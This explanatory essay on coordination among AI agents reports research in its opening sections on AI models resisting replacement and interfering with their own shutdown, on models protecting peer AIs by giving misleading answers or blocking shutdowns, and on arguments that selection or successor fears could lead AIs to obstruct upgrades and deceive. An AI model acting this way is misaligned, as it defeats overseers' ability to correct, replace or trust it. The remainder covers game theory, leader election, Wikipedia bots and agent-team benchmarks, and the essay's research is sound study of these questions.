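*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on whether a company should replace its AI system with a slightly better one. Each model saw the same figures twice, once in the role of the installed system and once in the role of the replacement. The bias score was the share of cases in which a model argued for keeping the old system when it played that system, but for switching when it played the new one. A model that judged only by the figures would score close to zero. Thirteen of the 23 scored above 40%, including GPT-5.2 at 61%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3.5%.

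The installed role seems to cause most of the inconsistency. Models asked to judge as outsiders tended to reach the same verdicts as models in the replacement role. Strongly biased models in the installed role often disagreed with those verdicts. They raised risks and switching costs that the scenario hadn't mentioned, but dismissed the same costs when they played the replacement.

The prompt's wording also made a large difference. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3 30B scored 77% at first, 68% when the prompt described the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the old system, and 32% when the prompt included an instruction to accept replacement. The same model argued for whichever system the prompt assigned to it. This is evidence that its advice is biased, but not that it wants to survive. Migliarini and colleagues say they measured choices, not motives.

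In trials that used the names and published test scores of real models, some models favoured their own product line. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials, but accepted Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, despite its stronger scores. In a mixed group, models with this kind of loyalty could act as a faction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the opposite mistake and often accepted replacements with lower scores than its own, so its low bias score may reflect excessive deference. Such agents would be easy to replace, but a group of them could replace good members with worse ones.

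An agent's behavior can depend on how the prompt frames its situation. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) simulated agents that needed energy to survive. When resources ran out, GPT-4o attacked another agent for its energy in 83.3% of trials, but in 16.7% when the prompt called the situation a game. These percentages would fit five out of six trials and one out of six, so there may have been few trials, and the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Four other models never attacked under either prompt.

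In a better-known series of experiments, a model learns partway through a set of maths problems that continuing will shut it down. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Some, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown to finish the problems. How often they interfered depended on how clearly the prompt told them to allow the shutdown and where that instruction appeared.

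Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined a similar set-up and concluded that conflicting instructions caused the resistance to shutdown. The model was told both to solve the problems and to let itself be shut down. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once in 84% of 1,000 trials when the prompt only warned that a shutdown might come and that the model must comply. When the prompt put shutdown ahead of everything else, the model complied in every trial, even after learning that a newer model would replace it. It also complied every time if the shutdown came after it had finished its work. Palisade Research, which first reported the behaviour, found that clearer prompts reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it. Google DeepMind accepts that a mild preference for survival could remain.

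A reader of the DeepMind post objected that its explanation missed the main worry. An agent with almost any task can work out that a shutdown would stop it from finishing, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. An explicit order may outweigh this reasoning in one case, but developers can't write an order for every case. Another participant replied that the results show only an agent pursuing its current task, and give no further evidence of a general drive to survive. Both accounts fit the experiment. The objection is stronger for agents that work on long projects with broad instructions, where unforeseen conflicts are more likely.

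Some models also protect other models. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, took steps to keep another AI running, such as giving misleading answers or interfering with a shutdown, although nobody had told them to protect it. They did this more often for peers that had been cooperative, and they protected themselves more when a peer was present.

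An agent can lack self-interest and still fail the people it works for. Helping a peer at the expense of one's own task isn't selfish by the usual definition. But agents that protect one another against their principal's instructions have formed a faction, and their loyalty would make that faction harder to break up.

### How selfish AI could arise without anyone wanting it

Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that unselfish agents may not survive competition, even if developers can build them. Natural selection requires variation, inheritance, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems meet all three conditions because developers make many different models, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds. Companies and armies under pressure from rivals will adopt the systems that give them an advantage. Hendrycks expects this process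 to favour AIs that gain influence, resist replacement, and deceive people when doing so helps them. He calls such AIs selfish in roughly the sense in which biologists call genes selfish, so he is not making a claim about what the AIs want.

Selection in the prisoner's dilemma works the same way. Suppose two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0. Half of a large population always cooperates and half always defects. If players meet at random, cooperators average 1 and defectors average 2. Each type then grows in proportion to its average payoff. If *x* is the cooperators' share, *f* their average payoff and *m* the average payoff of the whole population, their next share is *xf*/*m*. After the first step, their share is ½ × 1/1.5 = ⅓. It then falls to 1/6 and 1/21, while the population's average payoff drops from 1.5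 to about 1.05. This happens even though no player changes strategy or wants the cooperators to disappear.

Tewolde and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind using payoffs that real models had earned. Without rules to support cooperation, the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o, died out and everyone's payoffs fell. When the players could sign contracts, appoint a mediator or play the same partner repeatedly, selection made cooperative outcomes almost universal. Competition can therefore favour selfish or cooperative AI, depending on the rules.

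The legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) gives another reason why AI might protect itself. People fear AI that is more capable than they are because its aims may differ from theirs, and an AI would have the same reason to fear a more capable successor. Suppose a company asks its AI security reviewer to help train a replacement. If the reviewer can't be sure that the replacement will care as much about security, it could serve its present goal by obstructing the work. It would then protect itself without valuing its own survival, and an ordinary upgrade would create the threat without any new rivals. The Qwen3 result partly fits this argument, because the model resisted less when its successor sounded like a continuation of itself. But the model was responding to one sentence in a prompt, which is weak evidence that it would act on such a fear.

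Both arguments are much weaker for copies of one model under one owner. Selection can act only on inherited differences, and copies with the same weights have none. If the owner deletes the slowest agent and starts another copy of the fastest, the new agent has the same weights as the one it replaces. In the formula, *x* starts at 1 and stays there. A copy also has little reason to guard against another copy because, as Sotala observed, their shared goal survives if one of them is deleted.

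An owner who compares whole groups would also tend to select for cooperation by keeping models whose copies work well together. This reply is limited, though, because notes and memories can pass from one agent to the next, and these may differ even when the weights don't. If developers train a model by scoring each copy separately, they may reward behavior that helps one copy but harms the others. The owner must also choose among models from competing developers, so the selection Hendrycks describes continues there. Salib's argument also applies at every upgrade, because a new version is not a copy of the old one.

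### Conflicts inherited from users

A single owner can give all its agents one goal, but many agents will deal with other owners' agents. Affonso points to AI shopping assistants and to emerging markets in which one agent negotiates for the buyer and another for the seller. The buyer's agent seeks a low price and the seller's agent a high one, so even selfless agents may bargain hard, withhold information or walk away. Making them more loyal to their users could make the conflict worse.

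This makes the selfish instructions in *CoopEval* fairly realistic. An agent that maximises its own points behaves much like one that faithfully maximises its user's profit. Tewolde and colleagues scored outcomes on a scale from 0, where everyone defects, to 100, where everyone cooperates. Across four games and six models, the average was 7 when the agents had no help. It rose to 59 when they played the same partner repeatedly, 70 when they could let a mediator choose for them, and 80 when they could agree on payments that depended on what each did.

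In the prisoner's dilemma above, for example, two agents could agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator pays the cooperator 2. The defector then gets 3 − 2 = 1 and the cooperator gets 0 + 2 = 2. Each agent now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. The agents remain as devoted to their own users as before, but they need someone to enforce the payment. Hanson thought rules like these would give self-interested agents most of the benefits of shared values.

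Reputation worked much less well. When partners changed every round and agents could see one another's records, the average reached only 32, and it fell to 23 when the records also included past partners' histories. The agents even cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet. An earlier study suggests that people tend to be more generous when reputation is at stake than when they deal repeatedly with one partner. People may therefore still have an advantage over agents that serve many users and seldom meet the same counterpart twice.

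## Which coordination problems remain when every agent has the same goal?

Suppose developers overcame these difficulties and built ten agents that all want the same result for one principal. Economists call such a group a *team*, a term Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner used in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972) for members who share one payoff but know different things and act separately. A team has no conflicts of interest, but its members can still fail to coordinate their actions.

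### Several good outcomes

The two reviewers can share a goal and still choose different file formats. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people often solve such problems by choosing the option that stands out, now called a *focal point*. When he asked 42 people to name heads or tails and try to match a partner they couldn't talk to, 36 chose heads. Two people picked at random from that group would match about 75% of the time, compared with 50% if they flipped coins. Matching on heads is no better than matching on tails, but people expect one another to think of heads first.

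A shared objective makes focal points more reliable, because it removes the small payoff differences that disrupted matching in the experiments by Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich. But agents still have to find a focal point in their training or in the wording of the task, and two agents may notice different ones.

Even when one option is better for both players, choosing it is harder to justify than it looks. In the *Hi-Lo game*, two players each get 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if they differ. Player A does better with High only if the probability that B will choose High is above one-third, and the same is true for B. If each expects the other to choose Low, both do best by choosing Low. That outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing alone.

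The players in Hi-Lo already have identical payoffs, so giving them a shared objective changes nothing. Team reasoning helps, because a player who asks "what should we choose?" chooses High. An agent can therefore have the right goal and still lack the right way of reasoning about its partner. Team reasoning does not settle which file format to use, however, since "we should both use the same one" applies equally to either format.

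Copies of an AI system can also coordinate by predicting each other's choices from their own. Douglas Hofstadter described this in 1983 as *superrationality*, in which each player knows that the others reason exactly as it does. Two such players would both choose High and pick the same file format. People can rarely be so sure that others reason as they do. But the similarity makes coordination harder when the players need to do different things.

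### Messages that might not arrive

Agents that can talk could agree on a format, but messages sometimes get lost. In the two generals' problem, two armies will win only if they attack together, and the enemy may capture any messenger between them. If general A sends general B a time for the attack, A can't be sure B received it until B confirms, and B then can't be sure the confirmation arrived.

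No number of confirmations can guarantee a joint attack by two generals whose messages may be lost. Suppose some exchange of messages could, and take the shortest one that works. The general who sends the last message can't tell whether it arrives and so attacks either way. The other general must then attack even if the message never comes. The exchange would therefore work without its last message, so it wasn't the shortest.

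*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) added payoffs to this puzzle. A version of the game fits the security review. Agents A and B run two halves of a service, and during an attack both should switch to a new encryption key. Each gets 1 if both switch and 0 if neither does. If only one switches, it loses 2 and the other gets 0. Attacks are rare, and at other times both should keep the current key. Only A can detect an attack. When it does, the agents' computers automatically exchange messages. A's computer reports the attack, B's confirms, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost.

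If each agent looks after its own payoff and A never switches when there is no attack, neither will ever switch, however many messages get through. If B has heard nothing, there is probably no attack, so B stays put. If A has detected an attack but received no confirmation, either A's message was lost, with probability 0.01, or B's confirmation was, with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The chance that B has heard nothing is therefore 0.01/0.0199, or about 50.25%. By switching, A can expect at most 0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 2 ≈ −0.51, so it stays put. If B received one message and nothing more, the chance that A never got B's confirmation is also about 50.25%, so B stays put too. The same argument applies to every later message.

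A truly shared objective removes this paradox. Suppose both agents value the total payoff, which is 2 if both switch, −2 if only one switches and 0 if neither does. A switches as soon as it detects an attack, and B switches as soon as it gets the first message. During an attack, their expected total is 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 2 = 1.96. If A gets no confirmation, switching is still its best choice. The expected total is then about −0.01 if A switches and about −1 if it doesn't, because B may have received the message and switched alone, a loss that the self-interested A had no reason to count.

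The agents still fail in 1% of attacks, and they must also settle on a rule. If B never switches, A does best by never switching either, so the useless rule of never switching is also stable.

*Faulty Communication*, a later analysis of Rubinstein's game, finds that his conclusion holds with more realistic message timing and more than two players. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players, which restores coordination even between self-interested players if messages rarely fail. With the payoffs above and a 1% independent chance of losing each message, an agent that hears from the mediator can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97 from switching if the other agent follows the same rule. Switching is worthwhile as long as fewer than a third of the messages get lost. In a group of AI agents, a lead agent could serve as the mediator.

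### Knowledge in separate places

Marschak and Radner studied which facts each member of a team should learn, and what each should do with them, when communication has a cost. Suppose an urgent job arrives for two agents, A and B, each of which has a 50% chance of being free. The team gets 1 if exactly one agent takes the job and that agent is free, and 0 otherwise. No rule succeeds more than half the time. The team reaches that rate if only A may take the job. It also does so if each agent takes the job whenever that agent is free, because both are free in a quarter of cases and neither is free in another quarter.

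Better motives can't raise that figure, but the team succeeds 75% of the time if A first tells B whether it is free, because B can then step in when A is busy. This message adds 0.25 to the team's expected score, so the team should send it if sending it subtracts less than that. Copies of an AI model can exchange long messages more easily than people can, but each copy still has to read what it receives and fit it into its context window.

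Finding the best rules for a team also becomes much harder as the job gets longer. For example, an agent might receive one of two signals at each step and then pick one of two actions. Over three steps it could see any of 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 sequences of signals, and a complete plan gives an action for each. One agent therefore has 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible plans, and two agents have about 268 million combinations of plans. Over five steps, two agents have about 2 × 10³⁷ combinations.

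*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; journal version 2002) proves that the general problem of planning for two or more agents is *NEXP-complete* when they share one reward but each sees only part of the situation. NEXP, or nondeterministic exponential time, is roughly the class of problems for which a computer could check a proposed solution in time that grows exponentially with the problem's size. A NEXP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in that class.

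Therefore, no method can solve every such planning problem in *polynomial time*, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The worst cases probably take doubly exponential time, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. Planning for a single agent that sees everything takes only polynomial time. Planning is harder if that agent has a partial view, but known methods still take only exponential time.

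A lone agent can reduce everything it has seen to an estimate of the current situation and plan from there. In a team of two, each agent's best action also depends on what its partner has seen and how that partner will respond, so the two plans have to be worked out together. Bernstein and colleagues prove their result with a tiling puzzle. Each of two agents sees one position on an enormous floor and names a tile for it, and the team is penalized if the two tiles break the pattern's rules. Neither agent knows which position the other sees, so they can be sure to avoid the penalty only if both follow the same valid plan for the whole floor. Planning for the agents therefore means solving the entire puzzle.

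This rules out a general method for perfect teamwork, but it is little evidence about whether AI agents coordinate better than people. It concerns the best possible plan in the worst cases, while teams often need only a good plan in ordinary ones, and the same limit applies to people. Agents that constantly shared everything they saw could plan as a single agent, and copies of an AI could come closer to this than people can. But sharing takes time. In an example from Bernstein and colleagues, two robots pushing a box may do better if they spend less time communicating and more time pushing.

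### Ten agents and ten jobs

Dividing the ten parts of the security review is easy to plan and involves no hidden facts, but if the agents can't talk to each other, the result depends on how they choose parts.

| How the agents choose | Average number of jobs covered | Chance of covering all ten |
| :- | :-: | :-: |
| **All reason identically to one answer** | 1 | 0 |
| **Each has a 70% chance of taking the same favourite, otherwise a random other job** | 3.6 | 0.00000013 |
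| **Each picks any job at random** | 6.5 | 0.00036 |
| **Agent 1 takes job 1, agent 2 takes job 2, and so on** | 10 | 1 |

If ten agents each pick one of ten jobs independently and at random, the probability that nobody picks a particular job is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349, so they cover 10 × (1 − 0.349) ≈ 6.5 jobs on average. If the agents have to follow the same rule and nothing tells them apart, no other rule covers more jobs on average. In larger groups with one job per agent, the average falls towards 63% of the jobs.

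Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so copies of the same model seldom behave exactly like the agents in the table's first row. A model that strongly favours one option would be closer to the agents in the second row. People tend to have different tastes and skills, which can lead them to make different choices without anyone planning it.

The agents could instead choose a leader to hand out the jobs, but identical agents may be unable to. Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that identical programs can't elect a leader in certain symmetric networks if they make no random choices. For example, ten such programs could be connected in a ring, with no names and the same starting state. In each round they all send the same messages, so they receive the same messages, do the same calculation and finish in the same state. If one declares itself leader, the other nine do so at the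 same moment.

Fokkink's *Leader Election for Anonymous Networks* gives a related theorem for networks in which messages can take any amount of time. No algorithm that always finishes can elect a leader in such a network, because the messages may happen to arrive at times that keep all the programs in the same state.

Agents with the same goal still need some difference between them to settle who does what. *Leader Election for Anonymous Asynchronous Agents in Arbitrary Networks* (Dereniowski and Pelc, 2012) studies identical agents moving around a network of unlabeled nodes, where the only differences they can use are in their starting positions. Differences in context could serve the same purpose for AI agents. An agent that has just read the code for part seven of a program has a reason to take part seven, provided the others have read something else.

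Random numbers also work if the agents can compare them. Ten agents can each draw a number from one to a million, and the agent with the lowest number takes job one, the next lowest job two, and so on. If at least two agents draw the same number, which has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of happening, all ten draw again. Ties are possible in every round, so no fixed number of rounds guarantees success, but long delays are extremely unlikely.

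In practice, developers usually break the symmetry themselves. Claude Code, for example, has named teammates, a lead and a lock on claimed tasks. With a lock, agents can divide up the jobs quickly even if they choose at random. If one agent keeps each chosen job and the others choose again from the remaining jobs, on average about 3.5 agents still lack a job after one round and about one after two.

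Schmid (2011), in *Distributed Computing over Communication Networks*, notes that a leader can become a bottleneck or a single point of failure, and that the others have to elect a new one if it fails. Symmetry affects copies more than people, but it is still one of the easier problems to fix, because ten labels and one agreed rule remove it.

### Can copies of a language model coordinate without talking?

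*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu et al., 2026) tested whether language models can coordinate by using the fact that they are alike. The researchers ran thirteen models in one-round games without messages and told each agent that the others were running the same model. Each agent was to maximise its own reward, but in games of pure matching this is the same as helping the pair. The researchers rotated the labels on the actions so that a model couldn't appear to coordinate just by choosing the first option.

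They scored the best joint outcome as 1 and the worst as −1. A score of 0 meant matching the worst equilibrium in which both players follow the same rule. Suppose two players each get 1 for choosing different actions and 0 for choosing the same one. If there are two actions and both players choose by flipping a coin, they earn 0.5 on average and score 0. A score of −0.5 means the players earned 0.25 on average, so they chose the same action three-quarters of the time.

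Models generally did well when they had to match. When they had to differ, several smaller models did much worse than chance, including three of Google's Gemma models, which scored below −0.5. Sinishaw and colleagues conclude that knowing the partner is a copy helps in matching games and can hurt when the agents have to differ. But they didn't run the games without this information, so they can't separate its effect from that of the models' existing tendencies.

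The two large commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did well even when two copies of the same model had to choose different actions, with GPT-5.6 Luna scoring at least 0.86. When there are two actions, copies that follow the same rule on the same information can't differ more than half the time, so something probably distinguished these copies. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the agents had nothing to break the tie, but the researchers ran the copies as Player 1 and Player 2. If the prompts revealed those numbers, the stronger models may have used them to choose different actions.

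Larger groups did worse. The researchers put two teams of two or three agents each into games where only the number of agents choosing each action mattered. Several models beat the equilibrium benchmark with two actions, but almost all fell below it with three. In the game that rewarded teams for similar choices, the best score fell from 0.13 to below zero. A model that can match one copy of itself will therefore not necessarily coordinate with several. To limit costs, the researchers ran these games only with the eleven smaller models, so how well the strongest models would do is unknown.

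*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do when they share a goal but have no agreed way to signal. In one of its games, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which guarantees the pair a net 5. She can also turn a light on or leave it off without losing points. Either player can end the game, which earns 1 point if Alice does it and 0.5 if Bob does.

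The light is useful only if both players read it the same way. If they do with probability *q*, and Bob always guesses, the pair's expected payoff is 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 20*q* − 10. This is better than the safe 5 only if *q* is above 75%. A pair with no reason to prefer either code should remove the wall.

Many of the models used the light anyway, and pairs of different models averaged well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro took a lit bulb to mean a cat, while GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog and called this the natural convention. In one game, the Gemini agent wrote in its reasoning that neither code was better, but chose one anyway to avoid paying for the wall.

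Gemini 3 Pro coordinated well with itself because it kept to one code. That supports the argument for copies, but other models lacked a stable code of their own. Hayler and colleagues also tested telling a model that its partner was an identical copy. Without this notice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of cases. With it, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in only about 5% and otherwise turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the light. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, had removed the wall more than 95% of the time when they saw a dog, and this fell to around 50%. In this comparison, knowing about the likeness did make performance worse, because the models relied on a common understanding that they didn't have.

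More capable models weren't consistently better. The small Qwen3-14B played the safe strategy, but the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking didn't. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 more likely to remove the wall, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, each playing with copies of itself, had high failure rates in seven of the nine games Hayler and colleagues tried.

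Focal points can also compete. In another game, models wrote programs that had to choose the same lever as a program written separately. One lever had the highest payoff, 1.01, and another had a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the highest payoff, as team reasoning recommends, but Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six of its runs. Either choice would work if every program made it. Language differences can cause the same problem. A program that sorts the animals alphabetically will put "cat" before "dog" in English but *Hund* (dog) before *Katze* (cat) in German.

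Agents solved the light game by consistently removing the wall once they were all given a short written rule to avoid actions that depend on an arbitrary convention. The rule reduced failures in five of the nine games for GPT-5.2 and in six for Grok 4.1 Fast. But it also made agents too cautious in games where they could have built up a convention as they played.

Neither experiment shows that people would do better. In a hint-giving game for which Hayler and colleagues had earlier human results, the models matched people's scores but occasionally made mistakes that people would be unlikely to make. The agents in both experiments lacked the messages, names and task lists that agents normally have when working in groups, so the failure rates don't predict how often such groups fail on long tasks.

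### The Wikipedia bots

Simpler software with a common purpose had coordination problems long before language models. Wikipedia's editors use bots, small programs that do routine work such as repairing links. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) examined edits to thirteen language editions from 2001 to 2010 and counted *reverts*, edits that restore an earlier version of an article. Over those ten years, the average bot on the English edition reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human editor reverted other people 3 times. But bots made far more edits, and a smaller share of them were reverts. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that bots built to help the encyclopedia could keep reverting each other for years, probably because their owners had no formal way to coordinate.

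Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, replied that most of these reverts were routine maintenance. In 2009, for example, an editor renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and a bot updated a page that redirected readers to it. When another editor changed the title back, a second bot updated the page again, which restored its earlier text. Both bots used the same code and did what their developers intended. In March 2013, the bot Addbot reverted 146,614 edits by other bots on the English edition in a clean-up that Wikipedia's editors had approved.

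Geiger and Halfaker's best estimate is that only about 0.5% of the reverts between bots on articles were real conflicts, and at most 4%. In 93.9% of cases, the reverted bot never reverted back. A smaller follow-up, Newcomb and Mangane's *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, looked at four busy bots and found malfunctions but no evidence that bots were fighting one another.

The few real conflicts between Wikipedia bots are the best evidence here of which problems remain when agents share a goal. In July 2016, a bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references that it should have linked to an archive. AnomieBOT kept restoring them, and the two bots reverted each other 396 times, including 41 times on one page in four days. Their developers agreed completely about what the bots should do. CyberBot II still described each deletion as a rescue in its edit summaries, so anyone who relied on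 them would have missed the fault. In another case, an administrator changed one bot's instructions but forgot to change the matching page that guided another, and the two bots moved the same articles back and forth between categories.

These bots followed fixed programs and, unlike today's AI agents, couldn't discuss a problem. A human committee also reviewed each bot's task before it could edit articles, and administrators could block a bot that malfunctioned. The low rate of conflict therefore doesn't show how well a common purpose would have worked without this supervision.

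Mathbot, which maintained lists of mathematics articles, wrote links in a long form that FrescoBot kept shortening, and the two bots reverted each other 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012. Their developers had no fundamental disagreement, and Mathbot's developer fixed the problem once someone pointed it out. But when that developer and other editors disagreed about which pages the lists should link to, they took two months and 17,500 words of debate to reach a compromise.

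## How well do groups of AI agents do joint work?

Groups of agents that share a goal and can exchange messages could settle most coordination problems by talking or following a simple rule. Researchers have measured how well such groups perform, but the results depend heavily on what they compare the groups with.

If ten agents spend an hour on the security review and find more flaws than one agent finds in an hour, the reason may be only that they did ten times as much work. A stricter test would compare the group with one agent working for ten hours, or with the best report from ten agents who each review the whole program alone. If the group still finds more flaws, it has gained something from working together.

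### Ten agents together and ten apart

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the stricter test in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, using twelve tasks that included speeding up code for graphics chips, writing proofs that a computer can check and exploiting a web browser. Software scored every attempt, and each agent ran on the small model Qwen3.8-27B for twelve hours. Team members shared a forum for notes but had no manager or assigned roles.

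A team's score was the best submission by any of its members, so the fair comparison is with the best of ten agents that never communicated. Teams of ten did better than that on eight of the twelve tasks. On one task, classifying points in a network, teams averaged 79.0 points, compared with 69.1 for the best of ten separate agents and 52.1 for a single agent. Both groups of ten used the same model and had the same time, so the difference must come from what the team members shared.

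Wang and colleagues tried single teams of up to 100 agents on four tasks, and on each one the team of 100 scored lower than the team of 64. Splitting the same 100 agents into ten separate teams raised the score on every task, by between 8% and 30%. On two of the tasks, the single team of 100 scored lower than the best of 100 agents that each worked alone. Teams of ten did worse when one agent acted as manager and assigned the work.

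Several small teams can beat one large team because they make several attempts and the best one counts. If scores follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the best of *N* independent attempts averages *μ* + *aσ*, where *a* is 0 for one attempt, about 1.54 for ten and about 2.51 for a hundred. In the network task, single agents had a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should average 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 ≈ 81.7. Teams of ten had a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should average 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 ≈ 92.1. One team of 100 makes only one attempt, so its expected score is the mean for teams of that size.

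The formula predicted that small teams would outperform separate agents by about 13% in this task, and the measured advantage was 17%. It correctly predicted whether teams or separate agents would do better in nine of the twelve tasks. Some of the success therefore came from teams that did not coordinate with one another, because each had its own chance of finding a good approach. But this method needs a way to tell which attempt is best, and the security review has none because nobody knows how many flaws the program contains.

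Team scores also varied less than single agents' scores on eight of the twelve tasks. This doesn't necessarily mean teams are more reliable, because picking the best of ten independent attempts also reduces variation. If scores follow a bell curve, picking the best of ten lowers the standard deviation by about 41%. In the network task, the teams' standard deviation was only 28% lower than a single agent's.

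Two other comparisons controlled for cost. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), agents had to make a program run faster on a particular chip. For $300, a team made it 2.13 times as fast, and a single agent running the same model made it 1.65 times as fast. On a second task, the two were about even at $200, and the team's advantage was that it could spend more within the 20-hour limit. The single agent spent no more than $200, while the team spent $509 and raised its improvement from 5.6% to 8.3%.

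*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compares a single agent with a team that had fixed roles, in which one agent planned, another acted and a third criticised. With equal computing power, the team succeeded 1.5 percentage points more often, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the team had two to three times as much computing power as the single agent, both succeeded 73.9% of the time. Splitting a job into roles therefore doesn't always help, even when all the agents share a goal.

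### Many agents on one program

Every agent in Wang and colleagues' teams could submit a complete solution. A group building one large program has a harder job because its members' work has to fit together.

In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) used ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks. In each task, agents get a working program and its documentation but can't see its code, and must write a program that behaves the same way. Hidden tests score the result. A lead agent divided the work and combined its workers' output, and all the agents ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

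Teams outscored single agents but were slower and cost three to seven times as much. A team whose lead waited for each worker took about 3.5 times as long as a single agent. When the lead could keep working in the meantime, the team took only 1.4 times as long but scored about 6 points lower than when the lead waited. The lead often acted on partial results or ended the task before its workers had finished. No agent stood to gain from stopping early, so this was a coordination failure without a conflict of interest. More detailed instructions, including one to collect every report first, closed the gap in scores but eliminated most of the time savings.

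Workers helped most at the stage that was holding up the job, which in this case was planning. When they only explored the original program and made plans, while the lead wrote and tested the code, the team scored as well as one that used workers throughout, at half the cost. Adding more than four workers to write code made little difference, because it spread the code across more files that the lead had to integrate. This resembles the coordination neglect that Heath and Staudenmayer described in people. On another benchmark, where the files and an outline of the code already existed, workers helped most by writing code.

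In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) had agents work without a lead. The agents received identical prompts except for an identification number. Each chose its own piece of work, announced it, settled any overlap by message and merged its code with everyone else's. The researchers tested groups of different sizes on the five hardest ProgramBench tasks, using GPT-5.6 Sol and a six-hour limit. On average, a single agent passed 19.3% of the tests, a group of eight passed 20.7%, a group of 32 passed 26.5% and a group of 128 passed 28.8%.

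Up to 1,024 agents worked on one of the five programs, the document converter pandoc. The pass rate rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128, but only to 55.1% with 1,024. Every group had the same amount of time, so 128 agents had up to 128 times as many working hours as one. The results show that a large group can divide up a program without a leader and get further before a deadline than one agent can, but not that it does better than separate agents doing the same total amount of work.

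The agents sometimes worked together well in these runs. When two agents found that they had claimed overlapping work on the video program FFmpeg, one of them switched to a complementary part. In another project, several agents approved a piece of code before another found a case in which it failed. The group withdrew its approval, and the code's author fixed the fault. A group without dissent would have merged the faulty code.

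Agents can pass more tests and still not produce good software. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Wilson Lin describes an earlier project at the programming-tools company Cursor, in which a large group of agents built a web browser from scratch. He considers it a successful proof of concept that "fell far short of polished software".

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

According to the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that the company's models now sometimes train alongside other agents, with tools to message one another and encouragement to achieve objectives together. Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work. Older models may therefore have worked together poorly because they lacked practice, which later training can correct.

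The most prominent result came in September 2026, when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can develop a singularity in finite time. A singularity is a point at which the solution stops being smooth. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down in this way, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the result massive but "not without controversy".

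About 10,000 agents took part. They reached their answer about 88 hours after the first of them started, according to OpenAI's account of the run, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes. While working on Navier–Stokes, they sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. That is about 48,000 tokens per message, which suggests that they spent most of their effort on their own work rather than on talking to each other.

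Ethan Mollick, who teaches and studies management, writes in his newsletter One Useful Thing that the group had little structure. OpenAI gave groups of agents different problems, moved more of them to Navier–Stokes as they made progress, and used its Codex system to pass the best ideas between groups. Within each group, the agents exchanged ideas without a human manager.

Brown said he "wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent" and instead credited the strength of the underlying model, Understanding AI reports. He said 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI hadn't tested that because such runs are so expensive. The result therefore has no comparison group.

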